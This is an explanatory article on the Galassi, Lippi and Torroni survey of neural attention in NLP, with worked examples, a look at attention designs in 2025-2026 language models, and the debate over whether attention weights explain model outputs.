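# "Attention in Natural Language Processing": the survey by Galassi, Lippi and Torroni

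## The survey and its general model of attention

Attention is a mechanism in neural networks that gives each element of an input, such as each word of a sentence, a weight for its relevance, then combines the elements in proportion to their weights. It entered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing concerned with human language, through machine translation in 2014. It has since become the core of the Transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. By 2019 researchers had published so many variants, under so many names, that it was hard to tell which differed in substance. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2021) tried to clarify the differences in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, with one general model of the mechanism and a taxonomy of the ways its versions differ.

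Andrea Galassi, the first and corresponding author, was a doctoral student at the University of Bologna at the time. Galassi's *Curriculum Vitae et Studiorum* dates the doctorate from November 2017 to May 2021 and lists Paolo Torroni, Marco Lippi and Michela Milano as advisors. Torroni, the last author, was an associate professor at Bologna working on computational logic and argumentation, and Lippi held the same rank at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia. Galassi's thesis was on combining deep networks and explicit knowledge, which probably explains the space the survey gives to feeding prior knowledge into attention.

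Galassi, Lippi and Torroni posted a first version on arXiv on 4 February 2019, under a title beginning "Attention, please!". They submitted the article to *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* that July and revised it twice, changing their wording on attention as explanation, among other things. The journal accepted it in August 2020 and printed it in the October 2021 issue. Although the issue is dated 2021, the newest works in the reference list are from 2019. The original title can be confused with that of a different survey, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021).

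The survey covers attention over text represented as vectors. Besides the model and the taxonomy, it discusses the uses of attention, open problems, and ways to build prior knowledge into attention. In one example, a translation system tracks how much weight each source word has received and feeds this record back into the attention step, which helps to prevent words from going untranslated. In another, a model trained on eye-tracking data predicts how long people spend reading each word, and a sentiment classifier uses the predicted times as its relevance scores.

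Galassi and colleagues write that they chart "a vast portion of the approaches in the literature", but they don't cover every architecture. They attribute the lack of an earlier systematic overview to the speed of advances in the field, and a complete list would have been out of date before publication. They also did not run an empirical comparison. For a test of two common ways of scoring relevance in machine translation, they refer the reader to a 2017 study by Britz and colleagues. The systems in the survey perform tasks as different as translation, parsing and question answering, so their published scores share no common scale, and a fair comparison would have required retraining many of them. When the survey recommends a variant for a kind of task, it therefore relies on reasoning about the task and not on its own measurements.

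### The problem in machine translation

The survey introduces attention through a translation system called RNNsearch. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) presented the system to address a weakness in the neural translation systems of the day. In those systems, an encoder turned the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. Both were usually recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a hidden state (a vector summarising what came before) from step to step. A sentence of fifty words had to fit into a vector of the same size as a sentence of five, and quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer.

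RNNsearch keeps one vector per source word. The encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one running forwards through the sentence and one backwards. For each source word j, it joins their two hidden states into an "annotation" hⱼ, which carries information about the whole sentence but mostly about the words around position j. Before the decoder produces output word i, it has a hidden state sᵢ₋₁ left over from the previous step. A small neural network a compares this state with every annotation and returns a score for each:

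eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

Finally the system takes the weighted sum of the annotations:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The decoder uses cᵢ, its state and the previous output word to predict the next word. It repeats the whole calculation for each output word, so each one gets its own summary of the source. Because every step is differentiable, the scoring network learns with the rest of the system from pairs of translated sentences, and nobody has to label which source word corresponds to which target word.

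Bahdanau and colleagues trained RNNsearch and an encoder–decoder without attention on the same English–French data and tested both on 3,003 sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a machine translation's overlap with a human one from 0 to 100. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the model without attention scored 17.82 and RNNsearch scored 26.75. Even RNNsearch trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, higher than the model without attention trained on the longer ones. The RNNsearch trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no drop in quality on test sentences of 50 words or more.

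Some of that gain may not come from attention, because RNNsearch also had a second encoder network, which ran backward and added another 1,000 hidden units. The pattern across sentence lengths is better evidence than the overall score that the fixed-length vector was the problem. RNNsearch still scored well below Moses, a conventional phrase-based system, which scored 33.30 on the full test set. RNNsearch matched Moses only on sentences with no words outside RNNsearch's 30,000-word vocabulary, where a version trained for longer scored 36.15 against 35.63 for Moses.

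The researchers could also inspect the weights. In translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", RNNsearch matched "zone" with "Area", skipping two words, and then worked backwards through the phrase. For the "l'" of "l'homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the word after it.

### From RNNsearch to the general model

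Galassi and colleagues take this scheme and remove whatever is specific to translation. The input now appears in two forms, as a matrix of keys K and a matrix of values V. A key is a vector representing one input element, used to compute how relevant that element is. The corresponding value is a vector representing the same element, used to build the output. The query q is a vector representing what is relevant at the moment, and the model scores the keys against it. The calculation has four steps:

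1. A compatibility function f takes the query and the keys and returns an energy score for each key, a raw number for its relevance: e = f(q, K).
2. A distribution function g, most often softmax, turns the energy scores into attention weights: a = g(e).
3. The model multiplies each value by its weight: zᵢ = aᵢvᵢ.
4. It adds up the results to get the context vector: c = Σ zᵢ.

RNNsearch fits the survey's general model directly. The decoder state sᵢ₋₁ is the query, the annotations are both keys and values, the small scoring network is f, and softmax is g.

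Much of this model was already in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer. That paper defined attention as a mapping from a query and a set of key–value pairs to a weighted sum of the values, with a "compatibility function" supplying the weights. The survey splits that function into f, which only scores, and g, which only normalises. A designer can therefore change one and keep the other, as many of the published variants do.

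The survey uses dₖ for the number of keys and nₖ for the size of each key, whereas Vaswani and colleagues use dₖ for the size of a key, which is 64 in the main version of their Transformer. They divide the energy scores by √dₖ, which the survey writes as √nₖ. A reader who gives dₖ the survey's meaning in the Transformer formula would, for a sentence of 20 words, divide by √20, or about 4.5, instead of √64, or 8.

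Why have separate keys and values at all? The survey credits the separation to Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*. They worked on models that predict the next word of a text, and argued that a single output vector was doing too many jobs at once: it had to predict the next word, serve as the key for later look-ups, and store the content that those look-ups would retrieve. Splitting the vector into a key part and a value part lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 82.0 to 78.2 on a Wikipedia corpus, with the number of parameters held constant. A third part reserved for prediction brought it down to 75.8. (The title refers to a less welcome finding. The model mostly used the last five positions, and a much simpler network that just joined together its recent outputs did about as well,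 at 75.9.)

The credit should go back at least a year further, to Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), whose *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* is among the works Daniluk and colleagues name as inspiration. Their system answers questions about films by comparing the question with each key, applying softmax, and returning the weighted sum of the values, which is essentially the general model. The split is useful because a key can be a stretch of text from a Wikipedia article, which is likely to resemble the question, while the value is the title of the film, which is likely to be the answer. Reading from Wikipedia articles, the system got 76.2% of questions right, against 69.9% for a memory network without the split.

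The query is optional. In document classification there is often nothing to compare the text with, so the model scores the keys without one. Attention then works as a kind of feature selection, reducing a long document to one vector. In translation the query changes at every step. In sentiment analysis it can represent the topic being discussed, so that the same review produces one context vector for the food and another for the service.

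Galassi and colleagues say the compression saves computation, since later layers have less to process. This is true when there is one query. But the most common form of self-attention, which uses only the input sequence and takes each element in turn as the query, produces one context vector for each input element, so it doesn't shorten the sequence.

### A worked example

This example has three input elements with two-dimensional keys, so in the survey's notation dₖ is 3 and nₖ is 2. The values are single numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and the query is (1, 0). The compatibility function is the dot product, which multiplies the matching components of two vectors and adds the results. The distribution function is softmax.

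| Element | Key | Value | Energy score | Attention weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 10 | 2 | 0.665 | 6.65 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 20 | 1 | 0.245 | 4.89 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 30 | 0 | 0.090 | 2.70 |

The first energy score is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, and the other two are calculated the same way. For softmax, exp(2), exp(1) and exp(0) are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the weights. The last column adds up to the context value, about 14.2.

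The result is a weighted average of the three values, closest to that of the first element. The third element contributes even though its energy score is zero, because softmax never returns a weight of exactly zero. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so an element that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.72 times its weight, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Changing the query to (0, 1) reverses the scores and raises the context value to about 25.8, although the keys and values are the same. Changing the values would change the output but not the weights.

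### One idea under several names

One argument for a common model was that papers used different names for similar techniques. Wang, Liu and Zhao (2016), in *Inner Attention based Recurrent Neural Networks for Answer Selection*, noticed that attention over the hidden states of a recurrent network favours the end of a sentence, or both ends if the network is bidirectional, because later states have accumulated more information. They therefore weighted the word vectors before the recurrent network processed them, and called this "inner attention". Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Word Attention for Sequence to Sequence Text Understanding*, also applied attention to word-level representations, in summarisation and translation, and called it "word attention".

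Wang and colleagues pass the weighted word vectors to a recurrent network one by one, so their system stops at step 3 of the general model, before any summing, while Wu and colleagues add a word-level context to the usual one. But in the survey's terms, both systems use keys that represent words in isolation rather than in context. Someone searching the literature for either name could easily miss the other.

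The term "context vector" has the opposite problem, because it has been used for several things. In older translation systems it meant the single fixed vector that the encoder passed to the decoder. In RNNsearch it means the weighted sum, which is computed anew for every output word, and the survey keeps this meaning. In a 2016 system for classifying documents, Yang and colleagues used the term for a learned vector that enters early in the calculation, where it helps to compute the energy scores. Galassi and colleagues rename this vector the "importance vector".

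Researchers have used the term "deterministic attention" inconsistently. Some used it for models that pick out the relevant words by a fixed rule, for instance from a parse tree. Others used it for ordinary softmax attention, to distinguish it from models that draw one element at random according to the weights. Still others called ordinary softmax attention "probabilistic", because its weights can be interpreted as probabilities. Because of this confusion, the survey avoids these labels in the rest of its discussion.

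## The four dimensions of the taxonomy

Galassi and colleagues sort attention models by how they represent the input, which compatibility function and distribution function they use, and how many inputs and outputs they have (their multiplicity). They call these dimensions orthogonal, so a designer could in principle make each choice independently. This is mostly true, but convolution-based attention is an exception. It scores short runs of neighbouring keys against learned templates and produces a separate set of scores for each template, so the choice of compatibility function also partly determines the multiplicity.

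### Input representation

Keys and values can represent each element in context, using the output of a recurrent or convolutional network that processes the surrounding text, or in isolation, as plain word vectors. Models that use plain word vectors have fewer layers and take less computation to train. Keys can also represent the same word at different levels of processing. In a 2018 translation system by Bapna and colleagues, the keys are the outputs of successive layers for one word, and attention weights these outputs.

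Self-attention also belongs to this dimension. In its most common form, the new vector for each element can include information from any other element, however far away. Galassi and colleagues see this as a remedy for recurrent networks' trouble with long-range dependencies. The term also covers models that average the keys into a single query, and models with no query at all.

Hierarchical attention suits text with natural levels, such as words within sentences. The document classifier by Yang and colleagues scores each word of a sentence without a query:

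eᵢ = wᵀ tanh(Wkᵢ + b)

W and b are learned, and w is the importance vector, which defines what counts as relevant. Softmax and a weighted sum then give one vector per sentence. A second attention module combines these sentence vectors in the same way into one vector for the document. Other systems use one level to guide the next. Zhao and Zhang, for example, compute a context vector from a text's words and use it as the query for attention over the characters.

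### Compatibility function

The survey divides most compatibility functions into two groups. Functions in the first group compare the key with the query, while those in the second combine the two and measure the result against an importance vector. In the table, "act" is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and [kᵢ; q] is the key and query joined end to end.

| Function | Approach | Energy score of key kᵢ |
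|---|---|---|
| Dot | Compare | q · kᵢ |
| Scaled dot | Compare | q · kᵢ / √nₖ |
| Bilinear, or "general" | Compare | qᵀWkᵢ |
| Concat | Combine | wᵀ act(W[kᵢ; q] + b) |
| Additive | Combine | wᵀ act(W₁kᵢ + W₂q + b) |
| Deep | Combine | As additive, with several layers |
| Location-based | Neither | Depends on q and the position i, not on kᵢ |

The dot product requires keys and queries of the same size. The bilinear form removes that restriction because the matrix W maps the query into the space of the keys. Scaling matters for keys with many dimensions, because their dot products can grow so large that softmax gives nearly all the weight to one element.

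Concat and additive attention are the same function written in two ways, since W can be split into the columns that multiply the key and those that multiply the query. The additive form lets RNNsearch compute the key part once per sentence and reuse it for every output word.

In the base example, the query (1, 0) always gives the first element the highest score under dot-product attention. Under additive attention, the ranking also depends on the importance vector. If W₁ and W₂ leave the vectors unchanged, b is zero and "act" is tanh, the importance vector (1, −1) gives scores of about 1.00, 0.20 and −0.20. Changing it to (−1, 1) flips the signs, so the third element scores highest for the same keys and query.

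Galassi and colleagues recommend comparison when relevance is close to similarity, for instance when a set of keywords can serve as the query for detecting abusive language. They recommend combination when no representation of "relevant" is available, or when its encoding differs greatly from that of the keys, and give document classification and summarisation as examples. This advice is now outdated, since Transformers classify and summarise documents with scaled dot products. They can do this because they first multiply the query and the keys by learned matrices, which makes the score bilinear and lets the model learn a kind of relevance that has little to do with similarity.

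The survey also seems to overestimate the computation that deep attention requires. It multiplies the layer widths together, but the layers run one after another, so their operation counts should be added. With three layers of 100 units and keys of size 100, the survey's formula gives 100 million multiplications per key, while the actual number is about 30,000.

### Distribution function

The next table shows the base example with one part changed at a time. The energy scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the values are 10, 20 and 30.

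| Change | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Context value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dot product, softmax) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 14.2 |
| Scores divided by √2 | 0.576 | 0.284 | 0.140 | 15.6 |
| Sigmoid instead of softmax | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 38.4 |
| Sparsemax instead of softmax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Dividing the scores by √2 brings them closer together, which makes the weights more even. The survey classifies this step as part of the compatibility function. However, it classifies division by a learned "temperature", used in a translation model by Lin and colleagues, as part of the distribution function. Both steps divide the scores by a number, so the border between the two functions is partly a matter of convention.

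The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−eᵢ)), computes each element's weight separately. Galassi and colleagues interpret a sigmoid weight as the probability that an element is relevant, and a softmax weight as the probability that it is the most relevant one. Sigmoid weights don't have to add up to one, which is why the context value of 38.4 is larger than any of the three values.

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

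aᵢ = max(eᵢ − τ, 0)

Sparsemax sets τ so that the weights add up to one, which here gives τ = 1. Any element whose score is at least one point below the highest gets zero weight, and the second element is exactly one point below. If the scores are first divided by √2, the second element gets some weight, and the weights are about 0.854, 0.146 and 0. The survey suggests sparsemax for tasks where much of the input is irrelevant, such as summarisation.

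Hard attention draws a single element at random, using the weights as probabilities. In the example, it would return 10 about two-thirds of the time, and over many draws it would average 14.2, the softmax result. It takes less computation to run but is harder to train, because random selection is not differentiable and training therefore requires methods such as reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues combine the two approaches by selecting a random subset and applying softmax within it.

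Local attention keeps the calculation differentiable. In the version by Luong, Pham and Manning, the model predicts a position p, considers only a window of keys around it, and multiplies the softmax weight of the key at each position i by exp(−(i − p)² / 2σ²), which shrinks with distance from p. The survey recommends this kind of attention for translation and image captioning, where the relevant material tends to be in one place.

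### Setting the weights from prior knowledge

Supervised attention gives a model guidance, which it normally lacks, on what its attention weights should be. Zhang and colleagues first trained a model on passages that people had marked as supporting a document's category, then used its estimates of relevance as weights in a classifier. Attention can also be trained alongside the main task, as in LISA, which identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. One of its attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) learns to parse the sentence's grammar. A third option is to teach a model to match the attention weights of one trained on another task or domain.

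Knowledge can also enter through the distribution function. Some translation systems use the record of a source word's past weights, called its coverage, to limit the weight it can receive later. Others measure the distance between words by their grammatical links instead of their positions in the text. In "the keys to the old cabinet vanished", "keys" and "vanished" are five words apart but directly linked as subject and verb, so a syntactic version of local attention treats them as neighbours.

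### Multiplicity

A model can compute several attention distributions over the same input. Multi-head attention, the Transformer's version, gives each head h its own learned matrices for queries, keys and values:

headₕ = softmax(QₕKₕᵀ / √nₖ) Vₕ

Here each row of Qₕ, Kₕ and Vₕ is one query, key or value. The model joins the results of all heads and passes them on. In the base example, a head with the query (1, 0) returns 14.2 and a head with the query (0, 1) returns 25.8. The joined output keeps both numbers, whereas a single head would have returned one average. Designers sometimes add a penalty in training to stop the heads from learning the same thing. Multidimensional attention gives each component of a value its own weight. Label-wise attention computes one distribution per class, which may help show which words support each class.

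With two inputs, such as a question and a document, a model can use coattention, in which each input influences the weights on the other. Coarse-grained coattention uses a summary of one input as the query for the other. Lu and colleagues use it in a system that answers questions about images. They summarise the question, use the summary to attend to the image, then use the result to attend to the question again. Ma and colleagues compute attention in both directions at once, starting from plain averages, which is faster but filters out less.

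Fine-grained coattention scores every pair of elements. With the base example's keys and a two-word question with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question word 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Question word 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The model then has to reduce each column to a single score. Taking the maximum gives 2, 1 and 2, so the key with some relevance to both words scores lowest. Galassi and colleagues think this is acceptable when a match with any one word is enough, as with a list of abusive terms. Cui and colleagues instead weight the question words, then average the softmax weights from each. This gives 0.378, 0.245 and 0.378. Applying softmax to the maxima would give 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422, so averaging penalizes the middle key less.

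### Attention in language models of 2025 and 2026

The taxonomy was drawn from papers up to 2019. The technical reports of open-weight models are the best evidence of how well it fits current language models, because the makers of the strongest closed models publish little about their attention layers.

The central problem in these reports is length. In ordinary self-attention a language model compares each token (a word or part of one) with all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that first scores all earlier tokens with a small, cheap "indexer" and then applies full attention only to the best 2,048. The indexer's score for an earlier token s, given the current token t, is:

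Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The sum runs over the indexer's heads, each with a weight wₜⱼ that depends on the current token.

This fits the taxonomy well. The indexer is a second compatibility function, and the selection is a distribution function that gives zero weight to everything outside the top 2,048, much like the model by Shen and colleagues but without the randomness. Keeping the top two elements of the base example gives weights of 0.731, 0.269 and 0. The training also has a precedent in supervised attention. DeepSeek froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to reproduce the model's attention weights, summed over its heads. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality compared with the previous version, and the new model scored four points higher on one test of reasoning over long documents.

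The taxonomy doesn't capture the reason for selecting tokens before the main attention step, which is to save computation. Sparsemax also produces zeros, but it saves little because the model must first compute every energy score. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the computation in the main attention step grows with L × k instead of L², where L is the length of the text and k is 2,048. The indexer still examines every pair of tokens, but it uses much less computation per pair.

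Gated attention is a less comfortable fit. Softmax weights must add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and models tend to put the surplus on the first token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output Y of each attention head by a gate computed from the current token's hidden state X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication component by component. In models with 15 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, while using the same number of extra parameters for more query heads lowered it only to 5.953. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

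The survey mentions gating only as an alternative way to merge the weighted values, outside its four dimensions. A gate with one number per head could count as part of the distribution function, since shrinking the context vector is equivalent to shrinking every weight by the same factor. The function would then need the current token as an input, along with the energy scores. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives an average gate value of about 0.12, which would reduce the base example's context value from 14.2 to 1.7. It also notes that Qwen3-Next and related production models have adopted the gate.

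DeepSeek's next model gets a similar effect without leaving the distribution function. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a softmax with an extra learned term s in the denominator:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (Σₖ exp(eₖ) + exp(s))

With s = 2, the weights in the base example add up to only 0.60. With a single key and s = 0, the formula equals the sigmoid function.

The taxonomy falls short on memory because Galassi and colleagues estimate how much computation compatibility functions need but don't classify anything by memory use. A language model generates text one token at a time and stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key–value cache to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows with the text. Standard multi-head attention stores keys and values for every head. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share them. The ungated baseline of Qiu and colleagues has 32 query heads but only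 4 sets of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be with standard multi-head attention. Multi-head latent attention stores one small vector per token and shares it across the heads. The taxonomy classifies all three as multi-head attention, despite their different memory needs.

DeepSeek-V4 also shortens the sequence by merging each group of neighbouring tokens into one entry. The merging step is attention in the survey's sense, though it uses no query and computes a separate softmax weight for each component. The whole design is therefore hierarchical attention with fixed blocks instead of sentences. Each merged entry serves as both key and value for all heads, which makes the cache smaller but gives up the separation of keys and values that Daniluk and colleagues had argued for.

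*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) supplies the classification that the survey lacks. It groups savings in cache memory by the size of each entry, the number of entries along the sequence, and the number of layers that store their own entries. Every layer of the model computes its own queries, but some layers reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer, and some also reuse its selection of tokens. The part of the cache that grows with the text uses 890 bytes per token. A model that also has 40 layers, but stores eight sets of keys and values per layer with 128 two-byte numbers in each vector, would need about 164,000 bytes per token.

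Linear attention removes the growing cache. In its simplest form, the model drops softmax and uses the dot products as weights, so it can add up the products of keys and values in advance and discard the individual elements. In the base example, the sum is 10 × (2, 0) + 20 × (1, 1) + 30 × (0, 2) = (40, 80). Its dot product with the query (1, 0) is 40, the same result as 2 × 10 + 1 × 20 + 0 × 30. A thousand elements would still fit into two numbers, but with more interference between them.

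Kimi Delta Attention, a recent version, corrects this store as it goes. *Super Apriel* (2026) gives the update as:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

S is the store and I is the identity matrix. The factors in αₜ make old content fade at a different rate for each row. The first bracket removes what the store holds under the new key, the last term writes the new value, and βₜ sets the strength of the correction. If the key (1, 0) arrives first with the value 10 and later with 20, simple linear attention would retrieve 30. With β = 1 and no fading, the corrected store returns 20.

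One can force this design into the general model, because the output is still a weighted sum of the values. But each element's weight now depends on every later key, and the model never computes the weights explicitly. Classifying the design along the survey's four dimensions would capture its unusual compatibility function and lack of normalisation, but not the fixed-size store that is the reason for the design.

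A fixed-size store can't keep everything, so developers mix linear layers with full attention. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported better results than full attention under the same training recipe, with a key–value cache up to 75% smaller. One would expect that saving if three in four layers were linear, the ratio that *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also uses.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, combines most of these designs. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers of gated sparse attention, which select up to 2,048 positions per query. The model's predecessor, K3, had the same 69 linear attention layers, but its other 24 used gated latent attention over the whole text. K3 also uses attention scores to weigh the outputs of earlier layers, which is close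 to what Bapna and colleagues did in 2018 and fits easily under input representation. The taxonomy has no place for the mixture of layers because it classifies one attention module at a time. The mixture matters a great deal to the people who run the model, since a server for K3 has to hold two kinds of memory at once, including a fixed-size state for each request (LMSYS, 2026).

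## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

As they revised their survey, Galassi and colleagues became more cautious about using attention weights to explain a model's output. An example of such an explanation is that a sentiment classifier labelled a film review negative because of the word "waste", which had the largest attention weight. In the February 2019 version, they wrote that attention could help to "interpret and explain, at least to some extent" how a network behaves, and mentioned no dispute. By May 2020 they had added that attention cannot be considered "a reliable means of explanation", and they called the question open. Three papers testing whether attention explains a model's output had been posted in the meantime.

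The survey's final text still suggests looking at the weights when a network gives a surprising output, because they might show that it failed to use something relevant or used something irrelevant. It illustrates this with a hotel review whose words are highlighted by attention weight, first for judging cleanliness and then for judging service. The highlights come from a 2018 system by Bao and colleagues that derived its attention from passages people had marked as relevant. The example is therefore weak evidence about attention in general, since if the highlights look sensible, that is partly because of what people marked.

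Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible one is convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. For example, if a classifier called a review negative only because it was long, pointing to the word "waste" in the review would be more convincing than pointing to its length, but only the length would be a faithful explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019) note in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's output is incorrect.

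### The experiments of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two properties one would expect faithful weights to have. They trained classifiers on film reviews, tweets, news and hospital records, as well as models that answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results come from a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer.

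They first checked whether words with high weights also matter by other measures. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. Another was leave-one-out, the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Between weights and gradients, τ averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

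This contrast suggests that the encoder causes much of the trouble. The BiLSTM's hidden state at "waste" also contains information from the rest of the review, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on that word alone. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the many unimportant words in a text could add noise to τ. But noise should also have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out on every dataset except one.

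Jain and Wallace next tested whether changing the weights would change the output. For one negative review, the model put a high weight on "waste" and gave an output of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is positive. Moving the attention to "was" gave the same output, and shuffling the weights at random changed it by a median of 0.006. They also searched each text for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, and for many texts it came close to the maximum. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention off a few terms changed the prediction, probably because those terms reveal the diagnosis.

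The worked example of the general model shows why different weights can give the same result. Its values are 10, 20 and 30, and the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give a context value of 14.2. The weights 0.788, 0 and 0.212 also give 14.2, although the second element now contributes nothing. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves far more freedom to vary the weights. If all three values were 20, any weights would give 20. A recurrent encoder can come close to this by spreading the same information over many positions.

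Serrano and Smith asked the narrower question of whether the weights show which of the attention layer's own inputs matter, regardless of what earlier layers have done to the words. In trained models that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, they set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one. Removing the input with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in their main model, neither removal changed the decision in roughly 84% to 90% of test cases. This may be because documents contain repeated information, such as several sentences that each show a question is about sport.

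Serrano and Smith then removed elements in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. The attention order often beat a random one, so the weights did carry some information. In models without an encoder, the weights were generally at least as good as gradients. Serrano and Smith tested only classification and only the last attention layer, and they warned that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently.

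Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their use of substituted weights. They argued that because a trained component computes the weights, weights set by hand for each text separately may be ones that no trained model would produce. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged both possibilities, but thought a model should highlight every plausible explanation if there is more than one.

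Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to be adversaries, using this loss for each text:

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD is the difference between the adversary's prediction and the original model's, KL is the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much KL counts. On IMDb, one adversary's attention weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original's. Its F1 score, which measures classification quality from 0 to 1, was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Even under the stricter test, a model could make equally good predictions with very different weights. The text-by-text search had made this look easier than it is, because it found more divergent weights with less change in the predictions.

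They also tested whether the weights are useful to another model. They built a simple classifier that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and gave it fixed attention weights from different sources. The table compares its F1 scores with those of the original BiLSTM.

| Model | Source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
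| BiLSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM | Uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple | Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple | Learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple | Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple | Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with its own on all four datasets. With the adversary's weights, it did much worse on three of them. The original weights therefore aren't arbitrary, and tend to pick out words that carry information about the label. But this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. A doctor's highlighting might also help the simple classifier without revealing anything about the BiLSTM's computation.

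Some of the evidence that attention weights don't explain a model's output comes from models whose performance hardly depends on those weights. On one news dataset, the BiLSTM scored 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Almost any weights could replace the learned ones in such a model with little effect, so Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this kind of test reveals little about attention in models that depend on it.

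### How the survey reports the dispute

Galassi and colleagues report Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion that attention may explain a model if an explanation only has to be plausible and not necessarily faithful. They do not state this view as their own, though it fits their position that attention can partly explain a network but not reliably. A faithful explanation has to identify what drove the output, and the experiments had found many cases where the weights did not. Those experiments are not evidence for or against plausibility, because none of the three papers asked people to judge the explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that a claim of plausibility would need human evaluation.

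The survey also reverses Jain and Wallace's main result. They found adversarial weights that were very different from the trained model's but led to nearly the same output, and they objected that the output often hardly depends on the weights. The survey describes the adversarial weights as similar to the trained model's but leading to a different outcome, which would mean that the output depends heavily on the weights. A later survey, *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), describes the result correctly.

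Another doubtful passage concerns using attention to judge how confident a model is. Galassi and colleagues first suggest, reasonably, that nearly uniform weights may mean the model has failed to find anything useful. They then speculate that success may go with high entropy, or with weights above a certain threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread:

H = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ

For four words, it works out as follows:

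| Weights | Largest weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.36 bits |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

Uniform weights have the highest possible entropy, so the survey treats the same pattern first as a sign of failure and then as a sign of success. The threshold also conflicts with treating high entropy as a sign of success, since a large weight on one word means low entropy. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni probably meant to write "low entropy".

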